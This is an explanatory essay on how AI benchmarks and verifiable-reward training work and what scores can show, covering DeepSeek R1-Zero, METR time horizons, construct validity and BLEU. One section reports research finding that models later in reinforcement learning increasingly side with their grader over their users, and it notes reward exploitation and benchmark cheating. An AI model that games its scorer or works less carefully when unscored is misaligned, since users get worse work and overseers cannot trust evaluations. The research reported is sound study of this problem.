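Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users select the kinds of Arena prompt that match their work, weight each kind and recalculate the ranking. MiniMax-M1, for example, was 19th overall but first in mathematics, so a company that builds a mathematics tutor might have overlooked it in the main table. In a trial, ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models used the tool to look beyond the overall ranking. Narrower categories have fewer votes and therefore wider margins of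 error, and the tool cannot add questions that Arena's visitors never ask. A company would still have to test its final candidates on its own work.

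## Progress where a program can check the answer, compared with progress elsewhere

For most of the history of benchmarks, researchers used scores to find out whether an idea had worked, and then had to think of the next idea themselves. Developers of language models now also use scores in training. A program checks the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model according to the results, which are called verifiable rewards. The scoring program then helps produce an ability as well as measure it, so one would expect faster progress wherever a program can check the answer. Models have improved very fast at mathematics and programming. It is harder to establish how far progress has lagged in other work, and whether the lack of a check is the reason.

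### How a check trains a model

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early and unusually detailed public account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*. Its experimental model R1-Zero started as a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and saw no worked examples of reasoning. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The answers differed because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
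2. A program checked every answer. In mathematics it compared the final result with a key, and in programming it ran tests on the code.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. The training procedure adjusted the model to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The third step uses a simple formula:

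advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the four right answers, without being shown how to solve the problem. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

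DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, during which a program checked more than five million answers. A person spending a minute on each answer would need over 40 years of full-time work. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a prominent example of training with rewards that a program can verify, but the program checked only part of what DeepSeek wanted. It scored only the answers and their layout, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek had chosen not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, although this slightly lowered performance. It also used models trained on human preferences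 to reward helpful and harmless answers.

Faulty scoring programs do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer becomes more likely to produce such answers again. On a leaderboard, accepting a wrong answer gives one system too much credit.

### Wei's claim

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. He claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on checkable tasks than on others.

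Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable. The table applies them to writing a formal proof and to designing a new AI evaluation, a task that METR has given to models.

| Wei's condition | A formal proof | A design for a new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, once they agree on the statement | Only partly |
| A check takes seconds | Often, though not for very long proofs | No, an expert has to study the design |
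| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only as many as there are experts |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes for validity, no for importance | Experts may disagree or miss flaws |
| Solutions can be ranked from worse to better | No, a proof is valid or it isn't | Roughly |

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand. Benchmark builders do this, so a developer can use their methods to produce training tasks as well.

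His main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, nearly all famous benchmarks are easy to verify, and success on them can't show that AI would have done worse on other tasks. The second half of the claim is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task was not solvable.

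An easy check is also not enough by itself. A program can instantly confirm that two 300-digit primes are the factors of a given number by multiplying them, but a model that guesses will practically never find them. Every attempt scores zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. Wei's fifth condition addresses this by calling for a score that rewards partial success, which gives the model something to build on.

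Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and tries to improve on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones, where any reduction in size counts as progress. Wei notes that overfitting doesn't matter here, because people want the solution to this one problem. Withheld test items are therefore unnecessary.

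### Mathematics and proof checkers

Mathematics offers the best support for Wei's argument. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of advanced problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), and Epoch declared the section saturated.

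Epoch's corrections explain very little of that rise. Epoch found that 42% of FrontierMath problems overall were faulty. Even if the same share of Tier 4 problems were faulty, and all the 2025 model's correct answers were on sound problems, it would have scored under 9% on the sound problems.

Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence than benchmark scores because there was no known answer to leak. Models produced several between October and December 2026:

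- In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) accompanied the release of the proof, which also exists in the proof-checking language Lean.
- In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.
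- On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A small core program applies those rules, so a reader who trusts the core can accept the conclusion of a 76,000-line proof without reading the proof or trusting its author, whether human or machine.

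Someone still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the intended theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. A careless translator might write: "for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2." This allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows immediately from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The checker would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproved. The faulty translations of published theorems described earlier show that experts make such mistakes too. The risk is smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and familiar to many mathematicians, than for a new theorem that depends on a long chain of new definitions.

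A checker also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving or whether the proof helps anyone understand it. A program can confirm that Claude's shorter proof is valid and count its lines, but only mathematicians can judge whether they learn more from it.

These results fit Wei's prediction, although the proofs are not evidence of how the models were trained. There is also no field to compare with mathematics that is similar except that a program cannot check its answers.

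### METR's tests of both kinds of task

METR has come closest to a direct comparison by testing models both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that experts had to judge. On the checkable tasks, it measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

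Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

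METR had seen a similar split within one model in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it did poorly at choosing which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

These findings support the conclusion that models are better at tasks a program can check than at other tasks. They don't show that models are improving faster at the checkable tasks, because progress on the two kinds of task isn't measured in a common unit. Nobody can say, for example, whether going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is more or less progress than three doublings of the time horizon.

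The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

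METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test for the bias that METR may have introduced by recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also alter the doubling time. METR warned in June that the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended strongly on how cheating was treated.

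The two kinds of task also overlap. In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 with a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. A program can score such a task by calculating how closely a model's ratings match the existing ones, but this means treating people's judgements as the correct answers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes its agents' performance on AI research as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A program can test inference code for speed and correct output, so a lack of checks probably doesn't explain those failures. The agents may have failed because long, interconnected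 code is difficult.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that machine-scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and therefore overstate what AI can do in real work. From benchmark results, he estimated the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, and his estimate was 33 times the length found in OpenAI's internal work. The size of that ratio is doubtful because it rests on an extrapolation from an index of benchmark scores, not on METR's own measurements, and because some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Naam discusses both objections. The claim that the tests overstate ability is more believable, since OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite.

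### Other explanations for the gap

Models might be better at mathematics and programming because the web contains so much of both, often with solutions. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, suggests how much this earlier training text can matter. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that specialised in mathematics. With correct rewards, its score on a mathematics test rose by 29 points, but with random rewards it still rose by 21. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the training must mostly have brought out habits the model already had. Random rewards did not generally help other families of models, including Meta's Llama. The result shows that a gain from training with a check is not always due to the check, but it does not show that checks are useless.

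Verifiable rewards may have sped up progress that was already under way for other reasons. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability at about the time the first reasoning models, which verifiable rewards help to train, appeared in 2024. It cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Yet METR's time horizon had been growing exponentially for years before that. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, put its doubling time at about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had so far brought no very large jump. METR's latest figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

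Commercial demand would also have drawn money and talent into programming, even if code were hard to check. Companies pay heavily for coding agents, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. Demand is a poor explanation for progress in mathematics, however, because few customers will pay for a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Mathematics may have progressed because it is easy to check, or because famous problems carry prestige and the people who build the models are interested in it.

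A simpler possibility is that progress elsewhere goes unmeasured. If models had become twice as good at consoling a grieving friend, no leaderboard would have shown it. The people who benefited might have noticed, but they could not have calculated a doubling time. METR's evaluation-design task is valuable because it revealed an improvement that an automatic test would have missed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

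An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model only on checkable tasks and testing them on everything else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan and colleagues, comes close, using copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, which would weaken Wei's prediction of a jagged edge. But the other areas, such as science questions, coding and following instructions, were mostly ones where a program could compute the score. The study therefore does not settle whether practice at mathematics helps a model with an open-ended research project, and METR's results suggest that any such benefit has so far been limited.

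### Models that side with whatever scores them

Training against a check may also change what a model tries to do. Normally, the answer that earns the reward is also the one the user wants, so a good answer doesn't show which of the two the model was pursuing. Højmark and colleagues at the safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI found a way to tell these goals apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026).

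Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

The experiment compares stages of the same run, so differences between companies or model designs can't explain the shift. But it covers only one run, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The beliefs were also artificial. In ordinary use, a model may have no clear information about what would be scored, or no evidence that the scorer and the user disagree.

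Still, the result matters for every comparison between checkable and uncheckable work. A model that has learned to satisfy the scorer may work less carefully when it doesn't expect a score. Its benchmark results would then overstate how well it works elsewhere, even if every test item were new and every answer key correct. This danger is more specific than Goodhart's law because it should appear mainly in models that have had more of this training.

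### Why honesty and good judgement are hard to check

A program can check whether a statement is true if it has an answer key. It can't check whether the statement is honest in the same way, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes, and there is no answer key for beliefs. Someone can be honest and mistaken, or can tell a lie that happens to be true.

Rewarding correct answers can make a model less honest. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training pushes the model to guess.

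A better formula can repair part of this. Ask the model for the probability q that its answer is right, and charge a penalty of (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so its best strategy is to state its real chance of being right. A program can therefore measure one part of honesty, accuracy about one's own uncertainty, wherever the answers are known. But a model that scores perfectly on such questions can still mislead people with true statements. For example, it might tell an investor that a fund beat the market last year and leave out that it lost money in the nine years before.

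Good judgement does not meet several of Wei's conditions. Checking it can be very slow, as in his example of a new diet that takes a moment to propose and years to test. The checks are also noisy, because a sensible decision may turn out badly and a reckless one well. People also disagree about what a good outcome is, so an evaluator who chooses a single formula favours some people's views over others'.

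Judgement also includes deciding what to measure. Claude Mythos 5 chose the wrong measure of success to pursue, and no score on that measure could have revealed the mistake. OpenAI has divided its own research in a similar way. Its earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

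Developers can break judgement down into a list of items that a program or another model can check, such as whether medical advice mentions the risks of a treatment. A model trained on that list will learn to mention the risks. It may also mention them to a frightened patient who has already heard them several times, because the list has no item for when to leave something out.

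## What conclusions a score can support

A high score on a checklist of medical risks is good evidence that a model mentions the risks, but concluding that the model gives good advice requires more evidence. Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty because they cannot observe intelligence or extraversion directly, and they developed the idea of construct validity to deal with it. AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

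### Content, convergent and predictive evidence

Content evidence concerns whether test items cover the important parts of an ability. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for instance, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that success on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A developer who wants to claim general mathematical ability would have to add problems with larger numbers.

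A test of an ability should agree with other tests of that ability (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant evidence). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) looked for both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One was BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often, and accuracy is often the only bias result they publish with a new commercial model.

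Predictive evidence shows that a score forecasts performance on something else people care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict METR's time horizons. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. METR's tasks are largely about software, yet SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, perhaps because few models had both scores. A time horizon is itself a test result, however, and may not predict how useful a model is at work.

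### Raji's museum

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After walking through several rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" fail as the museum does, because they are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

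Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered by informally surveying colleagues. They dropped some because of licences or awkward formats, and others because existing systems already did too well on them. No theory of language determined the final list. ImageNet drew 45% of its images from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even a spice. Raji and colleagues do not think a larger dataset would solve the problem.

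A finite test can support conclusions about a larger set of tasks if its items are a random sample of that set. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them because the electorate is defined and the pollster can draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. The top score on GLUE therefore doesn't show that a model is best at language in general. It can still support the claim that the model makes fewer errors than its rivals on GLUE's tasks, or on new items from the same sources.

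Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to be used for concrete, well-defined tasks, as speech researchers used them when they adopted the common task method. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or writing test items that systematically check for particular weaknesses. Their argument is also compatible with treating scores as partial evidence of breadth. Success on 50 dissimilar tests is a better reason to expect a model to succeed on the next one than success on a single test, although no number of tests will cover everything.

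### The assumptions behind a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this kind of criticism into a procedure. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion, so the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. A researcher has to state those assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak. The table applies their conditions to three claims about models A and B.

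| Conclusion | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| A will answer more questions of this kind correctly than B | The items are independent of the models, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| A has more of the ability than B | The result also holds on other tests and metrics; the items represent the ability; the metric rewards it; for a hidden trait such as reasoning, a theory connects the trait to the answers |
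| A will work well enough in use to be adopted | The rule for adopting it reflects the costs of errors, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

Each row also needs the assumptions in the rows above it, so a claim about practical use is the easiest to undermine.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores do not show how accurate a system is at classifying images in general. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per photograph and gave full credit if any of them matched the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a system that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would get full credit. A system that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get none, even if the dog was sitting in a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka still consider the rankings good evidence of progress,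 because the order of models mostly held on other image collections.

Entrants in the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge used surveys of more than 4,200 American families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. The scores therefore could not reliably rank the models, but they did establish that every model predicted poorly.

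The results support the conclusion that the data social scientists usually have do not allow accurate predictions of young people's lives. Concluding that those lives are inherently unpredictable would require data that were large enough and included everything relevant. In later interviews with 40 of the families, researchers found influences that the survey had missed. One child had better grades than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside her immediate family.

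### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark papers give readers enough information to check such assumptions. Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models and found 2,189 matches. A language model screened these down to 522 papers, which 29 experts read, keeping 445 for the review. The experts answered the same 21 questions about each one.

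Of the papers reviewed, 21.8% did not define what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real lead from luck. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request.

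These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers showed only moderate agreement. The review also measures how well researchers documented and analysed their benchmarks, which is not quite the same as whether the benchmarks work. A test without a definition may still measure something useful, but its users will have trouble finding out what. Slightly more than half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity.

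### Human exams taken by models

Developers sometimes use an established human test instead of designing a new one. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on university entrance and law school admission tests with those of human candidates. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not indicate death, as it could in a person.

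An exam for humans can be short because people who have one ability usually have related ones. A law student who can answer hard questions about contracts can almost certainly also read a long letter and remember what the client asked for, so the examiner does not test those skills. A language model may answer the same questions without having the untested skills.

Psychologists can check whether a test works in the same way for two groups. They model the answer to item i as

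answer = aᵢ + bᵢ × trait + noise

where aᵢ is a baseline and bᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly the answer reflects the trait. If people and models with the same level of the trait would give the same distribution of answers, the test has what psychologists call measurement invariance. If the loadings differ between the groups, equal scores need not mean equal amounts of the trait.

A model can get a human-looking score on a personality test for the wrong reason. Suppose a questionnaire asks for agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverses the score of the second item. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, an average of 3. In one large human sample, the average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks ordinary even though its answers contradict each other. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier research that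 found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

*CogBattery* (2026), which compares people and language models on psychological tasks, provides some direct evidence that abilities combine differently in models than in people. Scores on its working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.32 among people but 0.08 among models. For another pair of tasks, the correlation was 0.06 among people and 0.44 among models.

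An exam is still an excellent test for a company that wants a model to answer exam questions. Sühr and colleagues argue that a human test cannot establish intelligence or personality in a model until someone has checked that it measures the same thing in models as in people. They do not claim to have proved that models lack these traits.

### Percentages without a unit

A valid test may still be a poor measure of how much a model has improved. A model that goes from 40% to 60% on a mathematics benchmark solves 50% more problems, but that does not mean it is 50% better at mathematics, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. The size of a gain depends on which items the designer included. If many of them require the same trick, a model's score will jump when it learns that trick.

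MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in the overall score, although nobody decided that it matters that much more. A model that improves by ten percentage points in law gains about 1.3 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.2.

The practical value of a point also depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99%.

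Ho and colleagues try to get around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is a measure of how steeply scores rise, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a = 1 and D = 0, the expected score rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% as capability rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. These equal steps in capability add 23, 15 and 7 points, so capability may be rising steadily even when gains on the benchmark shrink.

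But the steps are equal only because of the formula. Stretching one part of the capability scale and bending the curve to match would fit the results just as well. The scale's zero point and unit are also arbitrary. Epoch AI, which uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, calls an index value by itself "an abstract number". The scale is still useful for comparing models that never took the same test, but a graph of it alone cannot show that AI progress has doubled in speed.

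Some measures have natural units. Word error rate counts mistakes, and METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, although an hour of work is not equally hard for AI at every task length. For most other benchmarks, it is safer to report which model did better and which new problems it solved than to compare the sizes of gains.

### Why scores rise together

Benchmark results agree to a surprising extent, which suggests that benchmarks are not just arbitrary collections of questions. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

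Statisticians summarise such agreement by looking for a common factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the main factor accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between them, a single factor accounts for 76% of the variation in scores. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for 10%. Published figures are close to 76%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with signs of up to two more factors.

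This answers part of the criticism. Scores evidently help predict performance on tasks outside their own test, so a buyer who knows nothing else about two models should expect the higher-scoring one to do better on a new task. Combining tests also improves predictions. The scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone.

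It is much less clear that the factor is a single ability inside the models. Among children aged 4 to 14, spelling and running scores would be strongly correlated because older children are better at both. Language models have also improved across tasks over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after he removed the trend over time. Release dates therefore don't fully explain the factor. But the models are also not independent of one another, because their developers train them on overlapping text and try to raise scores on the same benchmarks.

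Model size is another explanation for the main factor. Kearns (2026) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. In *CogBattery* too, the main factor had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

The factor may matter less for choosing between the leading models, which are closer in age and size. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

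Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks. Models may have a deep general ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything, or developers may work separately on every skill customers want, so that all the scores rise together. Both would produce much the same correlations, but Epoch found a weak second factor that favours the explanation based on separate skills. Models that scored high on this factor were good at operating computers and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently did not spread to everything else. The difference matters to anyone with an unusual task, because separately trained skills might not help with it as a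 deep general ability would.

A strong common factor also makes it harder to say what any one test measures. Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as closely as tests of reasoning agreed with one another. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore good evidence of a capable model but weak evidence of reasoning in particular. Benchmarks scored the same way, whether by multiple choice or by a judging model, also tended to rank models similarly. A shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

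General capability is also a poor guide to safety. Desai and colleagues often found weak correlations between tests of the same safety property, possibly because researchers mean different things by "bias" or "refusal". Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that averaging the two scores would hide.

### Guiding development and certifying readiness

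In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses of the same score in mind. A developer uses a score as a compass, to check whether a change made the model better. A buyer or regulator may want a certificate that the model is good enough to use. Evaluators of public programmes have called these purposes formative and summative evaluation since the 1960s. The distinction also fits the interviews in which academics were more satisfied with public benchmarks than people who worked on products and policy.

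A benchmark used as a compass only has to rank systems correctly, so it can work even if the scores themselves are wrong. Koyejo cites the stable rankings on the new ImageNet test set as evidence that this is possible. He adds that the rankings also need evidence to support them, since unequal preparation for the test can change them. When a benchmark is used as a certificate, the score itself has to be meaningful and predict how the system will behave where people use it.

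The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A developer who compares two versions of a model by their BBQ accuracy and picks the wrong one may waste a round of training, but can try again. Suppose instead that a regulator lets lenders use any model with at least 90% BBQ accuracy to screen loan applications. Because the score depends heavily on reasoning, a developer could reach 90% by improving the model's reasoning without making it less biased. This would harm the applicants whom the model wrongly turned down, who had no say in the choice of test.

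A lender with doubts about the score could test the model on old applications before relying on it. Koyejo points out that regulators have less freedom to experiment. They often act only after harm occurs, through recalls or liability, or they must demand in advance public evidence that companies can compare and dispute. Companies will also optimise for whatever threshold a rule sets. A regulator therefore needs stronger evidence than a developer. In the lending example, that would include error rates on realistic applications, broken down by group, and an estimate of the harm each kind of error causes.

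Certificates of this kind exist for medical devices and aircraft, which have fairly well-defined uses. Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to produce a general certificate for systems that people can use for almost anything. Until someone does, a regulator can still approve a model for one stated purpose, or allow a limited trial that the regulator can stop.

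## Automatic scores compared with human judgement and real use

A regulator could learn from a limited trial whether people accept a model's work and benefit from using it. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of either. Researchers have compared automatic scores with human judgements for more than twenty years, first in machine translation and more recently in programming and freelance work. Automatic scores have usually ranked similar systems in roughly the right order. They have ranked dissimilar systems less accurately, and in several cases they have greatly overstated how much of a system's work people would accept.

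### BLEU and machine translation

Word error rate works badly for translation because it compares the output with a single reference, and a sentence has many good translations. Until 2002 researchers relied mainly on human ratings, which could take weeks or months, but developers wanted to check changes every day. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) offered a cheap automatic substitute and predicted that it would release a "logjam of fruitful research ideas".

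BLEU counts how many of a translation's words also appear in one or more human reference translations, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Repeating a word earns nothing extra. If a system outputs "the" seven times and no reference contains "the" more than twice, only two of the seven count. The program then combines the four shares of matches, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

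BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could output only "of the" and match perfectly. BP equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. An output half as long as the reference loses 63% of its score.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Monday morning", and two systems translate the same original.

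| Translation | Single words matched | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee will release its report on Monday morning | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.60 |
| The committee will publish its report on Tuesday morning | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.75 |

The second translation gets the day wrong but scores higher, because its one unmatched word is nearer the end of the sentence and interrupts fewer long sequences of matching words. Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for single sentences were unreliable, but they expected the errors to average out over hundreds of sentences.

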